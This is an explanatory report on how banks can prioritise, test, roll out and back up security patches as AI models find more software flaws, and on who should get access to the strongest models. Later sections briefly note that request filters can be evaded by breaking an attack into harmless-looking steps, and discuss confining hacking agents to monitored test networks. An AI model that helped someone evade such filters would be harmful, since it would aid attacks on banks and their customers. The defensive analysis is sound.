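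The law firm Linklaters warns that each new generation of models may make the previous round of testing for flaws incomplete. To limit the cost of retesting, a bank could review only changed code most of the time and search all of its code again when a much better model appears.

### Choosing what to fix first

No bank can fix every flaw at once, and severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), which orders federal agencies to judge each flaw instead by whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are already known to use the flaw, whether they can automate every step of the attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control.

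The table applies the method to three invented flaws, with deadlines from Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

| Where the flaw is | Severity score | Known attacks | Reachable from outside | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting program | 9.1 | No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| Remote-access gateway | 8.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
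| Program on office computers | 6.5 | Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |

A team that went by severity score would fix the reporting program first, but the directive puts it last. If all four answers are reassuring, the flaw can wait until the next major upgrade. Taking a machine off the internet can lengthen its deadline, and a newly discovered attack can shorten it.

The check for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy's summary of its guidance, CISA tells staff to collect evidence before patching, including data in memory that disappears when a computer loses power. They must report what they find within 72 hours of CISA adding the flaw to its list of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

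At one large agency, only 1 percent of the flaws needed fixing within three days and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

The method needs data that is often missing. VulnCheck, which sells such data, says that only 45.8 percent of CVEs have the necessary assessments, so agencies have to work out the rest themselves. A list of known attacks also misses attacks that nobody has noticed.

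Setting deadlines for each flaw separately can also underestimate the risk from small flaws that attackers combine. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an old flaw that got a two-week deadline in August because attackers can use it only if they are already on the machine. That deadline makes sense for the flaw alone, but a model that is good at combining flaws may find another one that gets the attacker onto the machine.

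It is too early to know whether the deadlines work, because agencies only have to meet them from 7 December 2026. In 2025, organisations fully fixed just 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Deadlines can change what staff do first, but they don't provide more people to test the patches. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

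### Letting AI write the patch

A model that finds a flaw can often propose a fix. The bank can then check that the exploit no longer works, run the program's usual tests and have a person read the change. Some bad fixes will still get through. A fix might block the exact input the exploit uses but leave the underlying mistake, or it might break something the tests don't cover.

AI's success at fixing software depends heavily on the type of flaw. In figures that Zhuo and colleagues collected in February, the best AI agents scored 78.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing ordinary bugs, but only 22.3 percent on SEC-bench, which tests patching security flaws. Both scores predate Mythos Preview, and current models would very likely do much better. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a model that programs well also writes good security patches.

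DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large public trial, the AI Cyber Challenge. In its final in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of those. The average cost was about $150 per task. Two months later, Google DeepMind said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects in six months. These fixes show that AI can write patches that maintainers accept, but the total doesn't include patches that reviewers rejected.

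Even with a low error rate, some bad patches can get through. If a bank uses 400 AI-written patches in a month and 95 percent are right, 20 are wrong. If tests and reviewers catch 16 of those, four still reach working systems. The *Sector Risk Advisory* from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing security information, tells banks to treat it as a red flag if a supplier installs AI-written fixes without testing them.

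### Releasing patches in stages

In a staged release, a bank updates a few machines first and updates the rest only if those keep working. Software can monitor the updated machines. If 2 percent of payments normally fail but 6 percent fail on those machines, the software can stop the release and restore the old version (a rollback).

Suppose a bank has 10,000 machines and updates 100 of them first. If the patch immediately crashes every machine that receives it, the bank loses 1 percent of its machines instead of all of them. A rarer defect, one that affects one updated machine in a thousand each day, has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a group of 100 on the first day, and about a 63 percent chance in a group of 1,000. Defects that appear only under heavy load, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, can go undetected through every stage of the rollout.

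The last machines to get the patch stay vulnerable for longer. If attackers take a month on average to build an exploit, a three-day wait gives them about a 9 percent chance of having one before the patch reaches those machines. The bank can reduce this risk by updating the most exposed machines early or by temporarily blocking the connection an attacker would use.

Rolling back a patch also restores the flaw it fixed. If the patch changed how a database stores its records, the old program may no longer be able to read them. If a machine can't start, staff may have to repair it by hand, as happened after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. For a system as important as the ledger, it is safest to keep a second working copy on the old version for a while, but that copy can cost nearly as much as the first.

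Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing and installation remain "stuck at human speed". So better automated tests would probably help many banks more than another search for flaws.

### What repairs cost a large bank

Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help with patching, on top of 3,000 staff in that area, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026). The contractors were still there in mid-October.

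The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the cost at a "couple hundred million plus" for the third quarter, but that figure also covers work on its money-laundering controls. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the money-laundering work followed a near-record fine, so it may account for much of the total. The 1,000 contractors would cost about $50 million a quarter if each worked 500 hours at $100 an hour, but the hourly rate is a guess and the estimate leaves out the 3,000 staff.

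Moynihan expects the cost to fall because "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". That is probably right for the old flaws that current models can find. But new code and better models will bring more work, so spending may not return to its earlier level. Despite the spending, the bank had problems in November, which Moynihan blamed on patching.

A small bank can't just scale down what a large bank does, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the bank. Reading 1,000 flaw notices a month at five minutes each takes 83 hours, whether the bank has 200,000 employees or 50. Smaller banks therefore need someone else to do more of the work for them.

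### Limiting what an intruder can reach

FS-ISAC warns banks about suppliers that rely mainly on patching, have no barriers inside their networks, or give people more access than they need. The warning applies equally to the banks themselves.

If a bank divides 10,000 computers into 20 separate zones of 500, an intruder on a branch computer can directly attack 499 others instead of 9,999, and has to get through a guarded connection to reach the payment system. Reducing privileges, which means giving each person and program only the access they need, limits intruders in a similar way. At Binance, the thieves used one developer's credentials and another's computer to reach the service that authorised transfers. If large transfers had also needed approval from a different team on separate equipment, those two developers' access would probably not have been enough.

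Banks should limit their AI tools too. An assistant that answers questions about internal documents doesn't need permission to run programs on developers' computers.

The evidence for barriers is mixed. An ordinary password screen kept an AI-assisted intruder out of the controls of a Mexican water utility, but AI models have crossed all four sections of one of AISI's test networks. A barrier is most useful when somebody is watching it, because it forces the intruder to do something that staff can notice. Yong (2026) notes in *When machines attack* that the new models can also help defenders detect and respond to attacks faster. For example, they could help with false alarms. If a bank checks a million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff have 100 false alarms to review daily.

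Separating systems can be expensive in an old bank, where nobody may know all the connections between programs. Staff also ask for exceptions, and once the bank has granted enough of them, the barriers block little. Patching tools need access to almost everything, so the bank has to guard them especially well.

### Recovering from a successful attack

Ransomware gangs try to destroy backups before they lock the original files. A bank therefore needs at least one copy that an intruder can't change or erase, even with an administrator's password. The simplest way is to keep a copy disconnected from the network.

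The bank also needs to know how long it would take to restore its data. Copying back 500 terabytes at two gigabytes a second takes almost three days, and staff must then check that the records are complete and the programs work together. A bank that has never practised restoring its data may learn only during an attack that the backup password is stored on a computer the attackers have locked.

An intruder may have been inside for weeks, so the bank should keep older backups as well as last night's. It also has to fix the flaw before reconnecting the restored system, or the attacker can get back in the same way. Backups don't help with stolen data, so a gang can still threaten to publish customers' records.

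While staff restore the system, the bank still has to make its most urgent payments. The American banks that lost a shared supplier's systems sent many of their payments by slower, more manual routes. Hospitals can prepare paper forms and printed medication lists, and water companies can keep staff who know how to run the pumps by hand. These arrangements are fairly cheap, but they only work if people practise them, and they can't handle the normal volume for long.

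These measures have a big advantage over patching because they work even if no one knew about the flaw. They also help after a failed update.

### Replacing risky code

Many serious flaws are memory mistakes, in which a program reads or writes outside the area of memory it should be using. Languages such as C and C++ allow these mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them, because the faulty program either can't be built or is stopped before it goes outside its area.

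Google's Android phone system provides good evidence that writing new code in memory-safe languages works. Memory mistakes fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google, mainly because developers wrote more of the new code in these languages. They left most of the old code in place, which is encouraging for organisations that can't rewrite everything.

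A program written in a memory-safe language may still fail to check whether a customer is allowed to see an account. AI models now find many flaws of this kind, so a safer language removes only part of the problem. Rewriting a bank's old programs can also introduce mistakes, particularly where nobody remembers why the original worked as it did.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including tool development. At that rate, a bank with tens of millions of lines of code could verify only a tiny part of it. AI models that write computer-checked proofs could greatly reduce that work, and small, critical components would be sensible places to start.

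A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. A verified payment program would still have sent money to the thieves in India who changed payment records.

### Who should get the strongest models

Restricting a powerful model is meant to give defenders time to patch before attackers can use it. But the head start may be short. Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, completed one of AISI's networks about three months after Mythos Preview did. The extra time also helps only if people use it to write and install fixes, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known patch.

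AI companies now offer several levels of access. Anthropic is replacing Project Glasswing with a wider scheme for vetted security professionals, while the public gets Fable with its filters against hacking. Reuters reports that the company also offers a scanning program, Claude Security, to a broader set of organisations than could use Mythos Preview. In the spring, OpenAI announced Daybreak, an initiative similar to Glasswing, for GPT-5.5. Downloadable models such as Kimi K3 have no such levels.

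Restricting access leaves out many people with good reasons to use these models. Small banks have had to rely on findings that larger ones share, as PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* describes. Other countries' access depends on U.S. government decisions, as the June order on Mythos 5 showed. Independent researchers can't check a company's claims about a model they can't use, and they may lose work to company teams that can use it.

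Wider release of these AI tools would help defenders, but it would also help attackers, who, unlike banks, don't have to test their work against forty-year-old ledger software. Filtering requests is an imperfect compromise because a small bank testing its own server may make the same request as a thief. Zhuo and colleagues add that an attack can consist of steps that each look harmless. Vetting users makes misuse easier to trace, but an attacker can steal a vetted user's account.

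Zhuo and colleagues propose confining the most capable hacking agents to closely monitored test networks and using what they learn to build agents that only defend. Defensive and offensive abilities may be hard to separate cleanly, since proving that a flaw matters often means exploiting it. Some separation may be possible, though, because Anthropic's Opus 5 got better at finding flaws while remaining well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

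A small bank may not need the model if its suppliers have it. Three firms dominate the American market for core banking services, so giving them access could protect many small banks. But the suppliers' checks wouldn't find a server that a bank had set up badly, which was one way attackers got into the Indian lenders. A trusted organisation could run the model for small banks and send them only the results. That seems better than giving everyone the model or leaving small banks to wait for news from large ones.

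### What only authorities and suppliers can do

Banks gain from searching the code they share for flaws, but no single bank gains enough to pay for the whole search. Aldasoro and colleagues want financial firms, central banks, supervisors and security agencies to cooperate, and to ensure that defenders get new models before attackers do. They also suggest that operators of important financial systems help test models before release. A shared list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief, so whoever ran the search would have to guard the results closely and pass them on quickly.

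Many of those results would go to volunteers. In November, Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If each took a maintainer one day to fix, clearing them would take about 20 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would cost roughly $4 million. This is about what Anthropic gave to open-source security groups at the launch of Project Glasswing, and far less than Bank of America spends in a quarter. Fixes may take longer than a day each, and even with funding, it would take time to find or train people who know the code. Still, paying maintainers looks like very good value for banks, especially if each report comes with a tested patch.

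Software makers also need stronger reasons to prevent flaws. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, considers banks fairly well protected but told analysts, according to American Banker, "That doesn't mean everything that banks rely on is that well-protected." Suppose a flaw costs each of 1,000 banks $10,000 to patch, and the software's maker could have prevented it for $1 million. Prevention would have saved $9 million overall, but the maker has little reason to pay for it if the banks bear the cost of patching.

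The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to change this. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also provide security updates for as long as they support a product. Some think existing rules are not enough, and *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by big technology companies. But strict duties could raise prices, and FS-ISAC advises financial firms to consider whether suppliers might pass on their security costs.

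Governments can also set conditions as customers. From 7 December, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, will require providers to follow new rules on fixing flaws. Providers that don't comply by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Banks that use the same services may benefit without negotiating.

Deadlines create a risk if they make every bank install the same patch at once. For example, 20 banks might have three days to install a patch with a defect that shows up within a few hours. If all of them install it on the first day, all 20 have an outage. If two install it on the first day, six on the second and twelve on the third, the first two can warn the rest, and only those two have an outage. A supervisor could organise this schedule and rotate which banks go first, though the banks that wait would need temporary protection.

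Under FedRAMP's rules, a provider that makes a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically may not need to fix it fully straight away. Bank supervisors could accept the same protections while a bank tests a patch.

### A short list for households and small firms

Most of this is far too much for a family or a firm with five employees. A few habits provide a large part of the protection:

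- Turn on automatic updates for phones, computers, browsers and the router, and restart them when they ask.
- Replace or disconnect devices that no longer get updates, and delete programs and plug-ins that nobody uses.
- Use a password manager, and turn on two-step login or passkeys, starting with email and bank accounts.
- Keep a copy of important files on a drive that stays unplugged between backups, and occasionally try to restore something from it.
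- If a supplier or relative sends new bank details, call them on a number you already had before paying.
- Keep a second way to pay, such as some cash or a card from another bank.
- In a small firm, let a specialist company run the email and website, and keep a printed list of customers, appointments and emergency contacts.
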